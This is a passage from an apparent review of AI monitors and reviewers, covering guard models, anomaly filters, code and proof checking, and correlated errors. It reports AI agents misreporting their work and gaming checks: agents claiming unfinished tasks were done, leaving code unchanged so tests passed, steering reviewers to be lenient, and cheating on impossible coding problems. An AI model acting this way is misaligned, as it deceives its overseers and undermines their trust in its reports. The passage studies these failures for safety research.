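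Many of these failures would look ordinary to a person, though they fall outside the guard's training data. A false report that an order went through reads like any other customer-service reply, and insecure code looks like ordinary code. The guard did worst on these ordinary-looking failures. Its training data contained only safe conversations and successful function calls, so nothing in it taught the guard to treat a false report of success as a warning sign.

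Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven failures and tested them on the remaining one. This clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming. On most of the other failures, it did little better than adding together what was caught by separate guards, each trained on one extra failure. Deployed guards train on far more varied data, so the percentages in the table don't estimate how those guards would perform.

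### What a filter for improbable text can see

Feng and colleagues also combined their guards with filters that look for unusual conversations. One filter uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

```
perplexity = exp( average of −log p(token | earlier text) )
```

A token is a word or part of a word, and its surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the tokens in a typical 200-token answer have an average surprise of 2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. Replacing 20 of them with junk tokens that each have a surprise of 12 raises the average to 3 and the perplexity to 20, so a filter could easily catch the answer.

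If one wrong comparison sign in a program has a surprise of 4 instead of 2, the average rises only to 2.01 and the perplexity barely changes. A threshold low enough to catch this program would also flag a large share of correct ones. The wrong token may even be more probable than the right one, as when a common misconception is easier to predict than the truth. A filter would then be more likely to flag the correct answer than the wrong one.

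Averaging can also hide strange text. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the same 20 junk tokens would raise the average surprise only to 2.02. Scoring short stretches separately would avoid this, but it still wouldn't show whether a fluent sentence was true.

The results fit this explanation. Adding the perplexity filter raised the guard's detection rate from 46.3% to 61.1% on jailbreaks and from 49.9% to 58.6% on sycophancy, where flattering language made many tokens improbable. The detection rate fell to 0.1% on both kinds of deception about tools, because only a few tokens were unusual and the combined score needed a new threshold.

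Another filter measures the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal activations and those of safe training conversations, which accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. It raised average detection of the seven unfamiliar failures to 38.1%, but also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the filter's training data reduced the Swahili false-positive rate to 7.6%.

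A hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations illustrates what these rates mean in practice. Of these, 98,900 are ordinary and safe, 1,000 are safe and in Swahili, and 100 are harmful, spread evenly over the seven unfamiliar failures.

| Reviewer | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 31 | 989 |
| Guard and perplexity | 36 | 1,098 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 38 | 1,973 |
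| The same, after 20 Swahili examples | 38 | 1,065 |

Before the Swahili examples are added, the Mahalanobis filter catches seven more harmful conversations but raises 984 more false alarms. Afterwards it raises only 76 more, which may be acceptable. Even then, about 29 of every 30 alarms are false, and 62 harmful conversations get through.

The benefit of the filters also varied between guards. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both filters slightly outperformed an unfiltered 32-billion-parameter guard from the same family. In another family, adding both filters to a 27-billion-parameter guard raised its headline average by only 0.4 points.

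Language models may also mark down good work that is unusual. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found that model judges systematically underrated code written by people.

The 2025 study suggests that human code may look less natural to a model than model-written code. If so, a filter for improbable text could make this bias worse.

### Planted bugs and plausible patches

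Models can be excellent at finding errors in short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models from different companies on short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with a planted bug. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. Asking them to explain and fix any problem changed these rates to 0.8% and 5.9%.

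Farrag's study repeated *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which had found much higher rates of false rejection. With the explain-and-fix prompt, the original models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. The newer models Farrag tested rejected 20.3% under the same scoring, and 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels. The checks in one of the original test sets had never run, so some programs labelled correct were faulty and the models had been right to reject them.

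Reviewers do much worse on patches that have already passed a test suite. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents wrote for Django, a large web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort levels and could access the code and run its own tests.

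| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low, medium, high effort | Correct patches rejected: low, medium, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

Part of the gap between 1% and 45% probably comes from selection. Shen and colleagues' wrong patches had all passed an earlier check, which removed the errors that were easiest to expose, while Farrag's bugs had not passed such a check. The patches also belonged to a much larger program, and a short bug report is a less complete specification than a programming exercise.

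Some of the accepted patches may not have been wrong. A model reread the bug reports and judged that, for 32 of the 55 patches, the report did not require the behaviour the stricter test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six. Reviewers accepted the smallest share of wrong patches when the requirement was clear, so 45% may overstate how often Opus misses a clear defect.

Opus often appeared to have memorized the official fix in training, but this did not seem to help. When it relied on the memorized fix, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have been checking whether a patch resembled the fix instead of whether the patch worked. Harder patches could also explain the difference.

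Even a weak reviewer improves the quality of accepted work. In a larger collection of Django patches that had passed the ordinary tests, 16.7% failed the stricter tests. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at high effort would accept about 76 of the 167 wrong ones and reject 48 of the 833 correct ones. This would raise the share of accepted patches that were correct from 83% to 91%.

### Flawed proofs

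Mathematical proofs allow a closer comparison with experts. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. Forty-eight people with advanced training and seven models graded the proofs. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 also failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed, the highest such rate. Many of the flawed proofs had a sound structure but a serious gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. Two of the more lenient judges also tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

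The study took the experts' grades as correct, so it could not reveal the experts' mistakes. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) estimated human error from proofs that two people had graded, and concluded that the best models judged proofs about as well as people. Its human and model results came from different samples of the same collection, so the comparison is approximate.

Repeated checking does not always help. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 passed seven of 48 proofs, all of which had critical errors. Taking a majority vote over five judgements did not solve the problem, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution. Voting removes random slips, but not an error the model makes nearly every time.

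Some apparent mistakes come from the grading scale or from unclear standards. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports 45 false acceptances and 76 false rejections among 1,000 graded proofs. In 32 of the 45 false acceptances, the human grade was 4 or 5 out of 7, grades that the model's scale did not include.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar result for code patches. Human raters initially disagreed about 34 of 115 patches. The counts imply that the model judge accepted 14 of the 25 invalid patches that raters had disagreed about (56%), but only eight of the 46 invalid patches that they had agreed about (17%). Nine of the 34 disputes were about unnecessary changes, eight were about unclear criteria, and only two were about whether the code worked.

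### Errors planted in research papers

Research papers are longer, and checking them can require outside sources. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewers then read the altered papers and clean copies.

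The best reviewer caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, caught 11% to 12%. The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, and nearly every system did better as errors became more obvious. This trend supports the claim that reviewers miss plausible-looking failures more often, because the team varied how obvious the errors were within the same papers.

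Misused citations were especially hard to catch in astrophysics. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of the misused citations, while no other system caught more than 27%. One of the other systems could have looked up the papers but never did. A sentence that misreports a source can be fluent, so a reviewer may have to open the source to find the error.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in clean papers were clearly false. Reports of mathematical errors were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% false in machine learning.

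*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, which left nothing improbable on the page. Litvak had replaced an earlier set of errors because models found them too easily, so these detection rates partly reflect how hard the final set was.

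Neither study had people look for the same planted errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did compare people and models on the same papers, by having 45 scientists rate reviews of articles from Nature-family journals. All three AI reviewers scored above the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure, and no human reviewer had mentioned 26% of the issues they raised. But the overlap between two AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between two people, so adding another AI reviewer contributes less than adding another person.

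### When two models make the same mistake

A second reviewer helps only when it catches something the first one missed. Suppose two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept:

```
both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )
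```

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both accept 9% of false claims. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, the rate is 16.6%. Replacing one model with an equally accurate but more different one might lower the correlation to 0.26, which lowers the rate to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 20% of false claims lowers the rate more, to 12.6%.

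The two correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They used probes on the internal activations of 15 open models. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another kind of probe, the figures were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Pairing models from different families therefore made their mistakes less correlated but hardly reduced the share of false claims that both accepted. The models judged fixed claims, so their mistakes may overlap more when one model reviews text that another wrote.

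Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answers. For example, two reviewer models can each judge "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" separately. If both models accept both statements, each has made an error. But this check misses consistent errors, because two models that accept only the false statement look just like two models that agree on the truth.

Other evidence suggests that changing vendors is not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models in general. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly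 all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

In mathematics, there is only weak evidence that language models favour work from their own model family. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such effect after accounting for the quality of each proof. In *BrokenMath* (2025), replacing a GPT judge with a Grok one left the scores nearly unchanged. This result doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges share, since those would also produce similar scores.

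*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, which is how much more often a model accepts its own wrong proofs than other models' wrong proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* reports that all but one of the models it tested judged their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. A model that makes an error because it misunderstands the mathematics will have trouble noticing that error on review.

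### Strange changes and ordinary mistakes in one reviewer

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing the two problems. It tests whether reward models still prefer the better of two answers after changes that should not affect the ranking. Some changes are natural paraphrases, while others include typing errors, odd punctuation and irrelevant added text. The table shows results for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

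| Type of question | Wrong choices on original text | Increase after paraphrasing | Increase after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 6.4% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 29.4% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 15.4% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

On ordinary chat and reasoning, the odder changes added more errors than the model had made on the original text, but on difficult chat and safety they added fewer. The comparison is imperfect because some of these changes are fairly natural, such as translating a text into Spanish and back. Still, it suggests that natural-looking errors are not always the larger problem for a model reviewer.

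Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On ordinary chat, this cut the average loss of accuracy across all the changes from 15.3 to 7.9 points, and it helped with kinds of change not in the training data. But errors on the original difficult chat questions rose from 29.4% to 33.6%, so the more stable reviewer was not a better judge of ordinary work, as was also the case with image classifiers.

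Newer judges seem less sensitive to wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded judges' grading criteria without changing their meaning. For several smaller models, this changed about 3% to 5% more verdicts than running the judge again with the same criteria. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also describes work in which retraining greatly reduced the credit that reward models gave to nearly empty responses. It has been harder to stop judges from accepting plausible errors. At high effort, Opus 5.5 still accepted 45% of Shen and colleagues' wrong patches, though some of those labels are debatable.

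Plausible errors are also common without an attacker. In one setting of *SWE-Proof* (2026), 421 of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to software problems counted as resolved, but a mechanical check confirmed that 122 of them (29%) broke a formal requirement. No study here gives a comparable count of strange outputs in ordinary use. The evidence suggests that plausible errors are the larger problem in routine review, though strange inputs could matter more when something is searching for the reviewer's weaknesses.

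Developers need to test whether a judge's verdict stays the same when only the presentation of a response changes, and whether the judge catches errors. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this by changing the layout or wording of a response while keeping its meaning, and separately by making a good response wrong while keeping its topic and structure. Both tests are needed because a judge that accepted everything would pass all the layout and wording tests but miss every planted error, and one that caught every planted error could still change its verdict when someone added a few blank lines.

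## Research written by AI agents

In most tests of AI reviewers, someone had planted the errors or already knew which work was wrong. Nobody knows this in advance for research into whether a new AI system is safe, and AI agents are doing more of that research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of them is scheming.

### How research without sabotage could fail

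The argument concerns a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps check the next, and people hand over more of the work in each round. Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and combine their results into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

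Bowkis and colleagues consider agents with no hidden agenda whose assessment looks good but contains mistakes that nobody notices, so developers confidently deploy a misaligned system. They set aside two other cases. A scheming agent could sabotage this research, or the research could fail to find any way of aligning Agent N+1, though the developers would at least know about that failure.

They distinguish tasks by how well people can judge the results. "Crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria on which experts agree. "Fuzzy" tasks lack such criteria, but some, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to judge. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much if they all tend to make the same mistake.

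Alignment research contains many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Instead they run honesty tests, or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful AI. A paper can have working code and correct statistics and still be wrong about what its results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call errors within a single piece of research "output-level failures".

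Human scientists make errors of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. The evidence that exposes a mistake in a safety assessment might be the behaviour of a misaligned AI that developers have already deployed.

This argument applies more to future systems than to current ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch and that these models pose little risk, so researchers can still learn from mistakes. They worry that methods developed under these conditions may stop working on more capable systems.

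### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no numbers, but an invented example shows how large the error could be.

Suppose that before anyone studies the agent, there is a 50% chance that it is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a non-scheming agent always passes. The tests all rely on the same theory, and the researchers are 90% confident in it. If the theory is right, a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each test. If it is wrong, a scheming agent passes them all.

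A scheming agent's chance of passing any one test is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 55%. Each paper can report this figure correctly. The mistake comes from combining k papers as if the theory might be right in one and wrong in the next:

```
treated as independent:   P(passes all k | scheming) = 0.55ᵏ
with the shared theory:   P(passes all k | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.1
```

The starting odds are even, so an agent that passed every test has probability s / (1 + s) of scheming, where s is the result of the relevant line.

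| Studies passed | Estimated risk of scheming if treated as independent | Risk with the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

After ten studies, the assessed risk is one in 400, but the evidence supports lowering it only to about one in 11. If the theory is false, the studies contain no information about scheming, and someone who knew this would still put the risk at 50%.

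Ten more studies of the same kind would lower the risk only from 9.2% to 9.1%. One piece of research that raised confidence in the theory from 90% to 99% would lower the risk to 1.1%. A reviewer with limited time may therefore do better to look for assumptions the papers share than to recheck each paper.

Finding those assumptions is difficult. Two papers that use the same technique obviously depend on each other, but other links may be unknown. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are linked on their own. Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat the same errors, as models do when they act as reviewers. Having an agent pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the result would depend on the agent's choice.

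Real assessments already combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight main claims. One of these, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on an alignment assessment of the current ones. Both sources of evidence could be misleading in the same way if models behave better when they recognise a test, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. The report also includes a review by Claude, which shouldn't count as a fully independent check because a model reviewing evidence about its own model family could share errors with the original research.

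### Mistakes unlike those people make

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. One reason is optimisation pressure, which leaves mostly the errors that reviewers can't see. Another is that agents may make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know to look for them.

These reasons may be compatible, because a mistake that people wouldn't make can still look like good work. The file name `scheming_test.py` is a possible example. Descriptive file names are normally good practice, so a reviewer could read the code and see nothing odd. The name is a mistake only because the model being tested might see it.

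If an agent often chooses names like this, the mistake is on-manifold for that agent, so reviewers will encounter it without anyone searching for it. But it may not appear in human research, where most reviewers learned what mistakes look like.

In a subtler example, the wording of a test might reveal to the tested model that an AI wrote it, since models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice. Like an image altered with pixel noise, such a text could look natural to a human reviewer and still be statistically unlike anything people write, so a natural appearance doesn't guarantee that an output is on the manifold of human work.

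Selection partly resolves the conflict between the two reasons. Reviewers reject alien mistakes that look strange, and training then makes those mistakes rarer, but alien mistakes that reviewers can't see survive along with the familiar ones. A reviewer who misses a familiar kind of error may need more time or expertise, while one who misses an alien mistake may only need to hear about it once. For example, once revealing file names are a known problem, anyone can search a project for them in a few seconds.

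So far the argument rests mostly on examples. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often alien mistakes occur or compare detection rates with those for human errors. Human researchers also select work to win approval from journals and employers, so the claim that AI research will be worse needs a direct comparison. In one experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose, an agent would hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would try to find them. This would show which errors reviewers miss, though errors planted on request may differ from those that agents make by accident.

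### Unfinished work that looks finished

The most detailed account of such problems in everyday use is Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). It describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt often ran them unsupervised for long periods on hard tasks that were difficult to check, which he notes is unlike typical use and probably makes the failures more common.

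The agents often stopped early and wrote reports implying that they had finished, with long lists of achievements and sometimes check marks. Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one task can wait while others run. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent described keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility".

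When Greenblatt asked the agent whether it had made the change, it said that it had not. Another agent built a set of questions that gave away part of their answers and showed him a tidy sample without comment. It identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. These failures looked plausible in a report, but a direct question exposed them, which makes them much easier to deal with than an error the agent cannot recognise.

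Greenblatt also used separate AI reviewers and told them not to trust the existing write-ups. The reviewers assessed fairly simple work reasonably well. On harder work, write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which agents cheated accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could misrepresent real progress. When agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that led to more lenient reviews.

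He also had the impression that a final reviewer judged a project less well if the agents had already used regular reviews to decide what to work on. This was not a controlled comparison, but it fits the claim that selection for approval produces errors that are harder to see, and it suggests that such errors can carry over from one reviewer to another. He estimated that prompts and reviews tailored to specific problems resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one.

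Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to appear to have done well, possibly to the detriment of other aims. He suspects it comes mainly from training on hard-to-check tasks, where graders reward work that looks good. He doesn't think it reflects a coherent hidden goal, and for many of his examples he can't say how much was misalignment and how much was lack of ability.

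He thought there was about a 70% chance that the specific behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and automatic checks don't help. These closely match Bowkis and colleagues' hard-to-supervise tasks.

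### Measured rates in later models

AI companies publish some relevant measurements in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. *Section 4a*, which summarises part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, gives results on coding problems that have no honest solution. Digital Applied (2026) cites the Claude Fable 5 card's figure for how often a model summarises its coding work dishonestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite the results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

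| Behaviour | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% |
| | Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 45% |
| The same, after an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |
| | Mythos Preview | 20.0% |
| Lying about having completed an impossible coding task | GPT-5.5 | 29% |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| | Fable 5 | 4.6% |

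Cheating on impossible problems did not fall steadily, but dishonest summaries, which are almost exactly the behaviour Greenblatt described, became much less common. The models compared come from different product lines, so some of this drop may not reflect progress over time.

A low rate on one test doesn't mean the problem is gone from ordinary work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5. The review found six recurring kinds of failure, including skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and guesses presented as facts.

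Newer models seem better still. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task, according to the model's September system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), from the same month, reports the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit. Anthropic had also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks and impossible ones, though it says the testing still has limits.

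The latest of these results came five months after Greenblatt made his forecast. Together, the results favour the forecast, at least for coding, but they don't test his more pessimistic expectation about work that experts struggle to judge. A grader has to know what the agent really did to score a summary as dishonest, and would have to know the right answer to score a conclusion about a future model's safety.

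### False proofs that looked right

Mathematicians can usually establish whether a convincing argument is wrong, although it may take them a long time. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five problems from their own speciality, maximising functions with diminishing returns. They expected that a strong student could solve each within a day. GPT-5 nearly solved three, and its valid answer to one of these refuted the researchers' own conjecture. Its proofs for the other two looked convincing until a detailed examination revealed deep flaws.

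In one of the false proofs, GPT-5 dropped a factor of at most 1 from a lower bound on the quality of a solution. Dropping such a factor is valid in an upper bound but not in a lower one. For example, if a company's profit is at least 0.8 × £100, it is at least £80 but may be less than £100. The step looks routine, and a reader following the overall argument could easily miss the error.

Another step used the Lovász extension, a standard tool for functions with diminishing returns, on a problem about a broader class of functions, for which the tool fails. A reviewer who checked only that the tool was real and relevant would have approved the step. To catch the error, the reviewer also had to remember when the tool works.

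Two false proofs are too few to estimate a rate, and GPT-5 is now an old model. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent experiment in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unsolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and those still unsolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new instance of the model that wrote each answer then reviewed it, and 84% of the answers passed.

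The models approved 84% of their own answers and rejected about 20. No expert checked the 105 they approved, so the 84% doesn't measure accuracy. GPT-6 Astra Pro approved all 17 of its answers. It may have made no mistakes, or it may have missed the same mistakes when answering and when checking, and the study's design gives no way to tell which.

Some of the counterexamples were probably correct but beside the point. One model used the trivial group, which has a single element, to refute a conjecture about groups, and another offered a one-point graph as a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who made these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. Answers like these show that the wording needs correcting, but the question the mathematicians had in mind may still be open.

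### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reader's impression by writing a proof in the programming language Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step, and fluent explanation, familiar notation and a confident tone don't affect the result. GPT-5's proof with the dropped factor would have failed in Lean, because it would have required proving a false inequality.

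*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures written in Lean. With a budget of $50 per attempt, the models resolved 147 of them. The conjectures are of uncertain importance, but Lean can check the 147 answers, so no mathematician has to judge whether they merely look right.

A model that can't get a proof past the checker legitimately might still try to cheat, for example by slipping in an extra assumption. Adamczewski designed the evaluation to be secure against such cheating. Strange inputs matter more than plausible-looking ones for a proof checker, while the reverse is true for a human reader. But strange inputs are also easier to manage, because engineers can list what a proof file may contain and reject everything else.

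The largest example so far comes from the company Axiom Math. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents to translate the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

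Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents will write more research than people can carefully review. Nobody could read the 43 million lines of proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* either, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. Such checking is also getting faster. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

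The work also exposed errors in the published human arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations that it had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof was false, and Axiom proved the theorem another way with help from the group theorists Lyons and Solomon. The theorem is still true, but the faulty argument had stood for 40 years in a field of experts.

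A separate Chinese project to formalise parts of the same classification suggests one reason why small errors last. 韩 (2026) explains in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that human readers naturally skip or correct misprints and wrong symbols. This habit is useful when the author had a correct argument in mind, but when an AI-written proof is false, a generous reader may repair the notation and assume that the argument is sound.

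People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A Lean proof that the trivial group refutes a badly worded conjecture would be valid but wouldn't settle the question people meant to ask. Much of a safety assessment can't be written as a formal statement, including the judgement that a test predicts how a model will behave once deployed. Lean could confirm that the risk in the ten-study example is 0.25% if the studies are independent, but it could not show that they all depend on the same theory.

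## Training reviewers on convincing wrong answers

Proof checkers can't verify most of what AI systems produce, so reviewers have to get better at spotting plausible errors. One way to train them is with a collection of wrong answers made to be as convincing as possible.

### One model in two roles

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to check the work of a larger one, the prover. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The team combined GSM, a set of school arithmetic questions with known answers, with about 100,000 similar problems made with ChatGPT. They gave each model half of the combined set, so the two never trained on the same problem.

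The prover had two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. As the "sneaky" prover, it received a prompt asking for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. A program compared each final answer with the known correct answer, so nobody had to judge which solutions were wrong.

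Each round had two stages. The verifier first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem x:

```
minimise over V:   average of  −log σ( V(x, correct) − V(x, wrong) )  +  λV²
```

The first term is the usual loss for a reward model, and the second keeps the scores V close to zero. The prover then trained against this verifier. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role. The reward was

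```
 V′    if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role
−V′    if V′ > 0 and it does not
−1     if V′ ≤ 0
```

The prover's solution should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. At the end of the round, the team added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and restarted both models from their original weights.

This is adversarial training, in which the sneaky prover searches for the verifier's mistakes and the verifier trains on them. Unlike a norm-bounded attacker, the sneaky prover can write anything that ends in a wrong answer, though a small KL penalty helps keep the text natural. The known answer keeps the label correct, whereas in the image version of this training, a generator for a single class was supposed to do so.

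The method therefore depends on having true answers. Without them, the team could not have rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong or taught the verifier which solutions to reject. The hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues have no such answers.

### From rambling to a wrong division

In early rounds, sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks. One that scored well discussed a lemonade seller's motives and relatives at length. By round 3, a solution to a problem about painting an apartment made only one mistake, which was to calculate 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore had the two flatmates buy four gallons of paint instead of three, and the rest of the working followed correctly.

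Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the lowest rating stayed very low, so the flaws were becoming limited to fewer steps. But a solution only had to convince the verifier, and another high-scoring one from round 3 included the claim that November has 11 days, which few people would accept.

At first, when the verifier had little training, strange text fooled it. Retraining made such text less effective, and the prover then began producing otherwise normal solutions that contained errors. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and the prover wrote long, repetitive passages about defining useful concepts. A developer may need to stop a reviewer from accepting nonsense before this kind of training produces many plausible errors.

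### How much harder the verifier became to fool

Kirchner and colleagues tracked the verifier's progress by training new sneaky provers against it and counting the steps each needed to succeed. For two of the three kinds of sneaky prover, success meant that 95% of the solutions were wrong and the verifier scored the wrong ones as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

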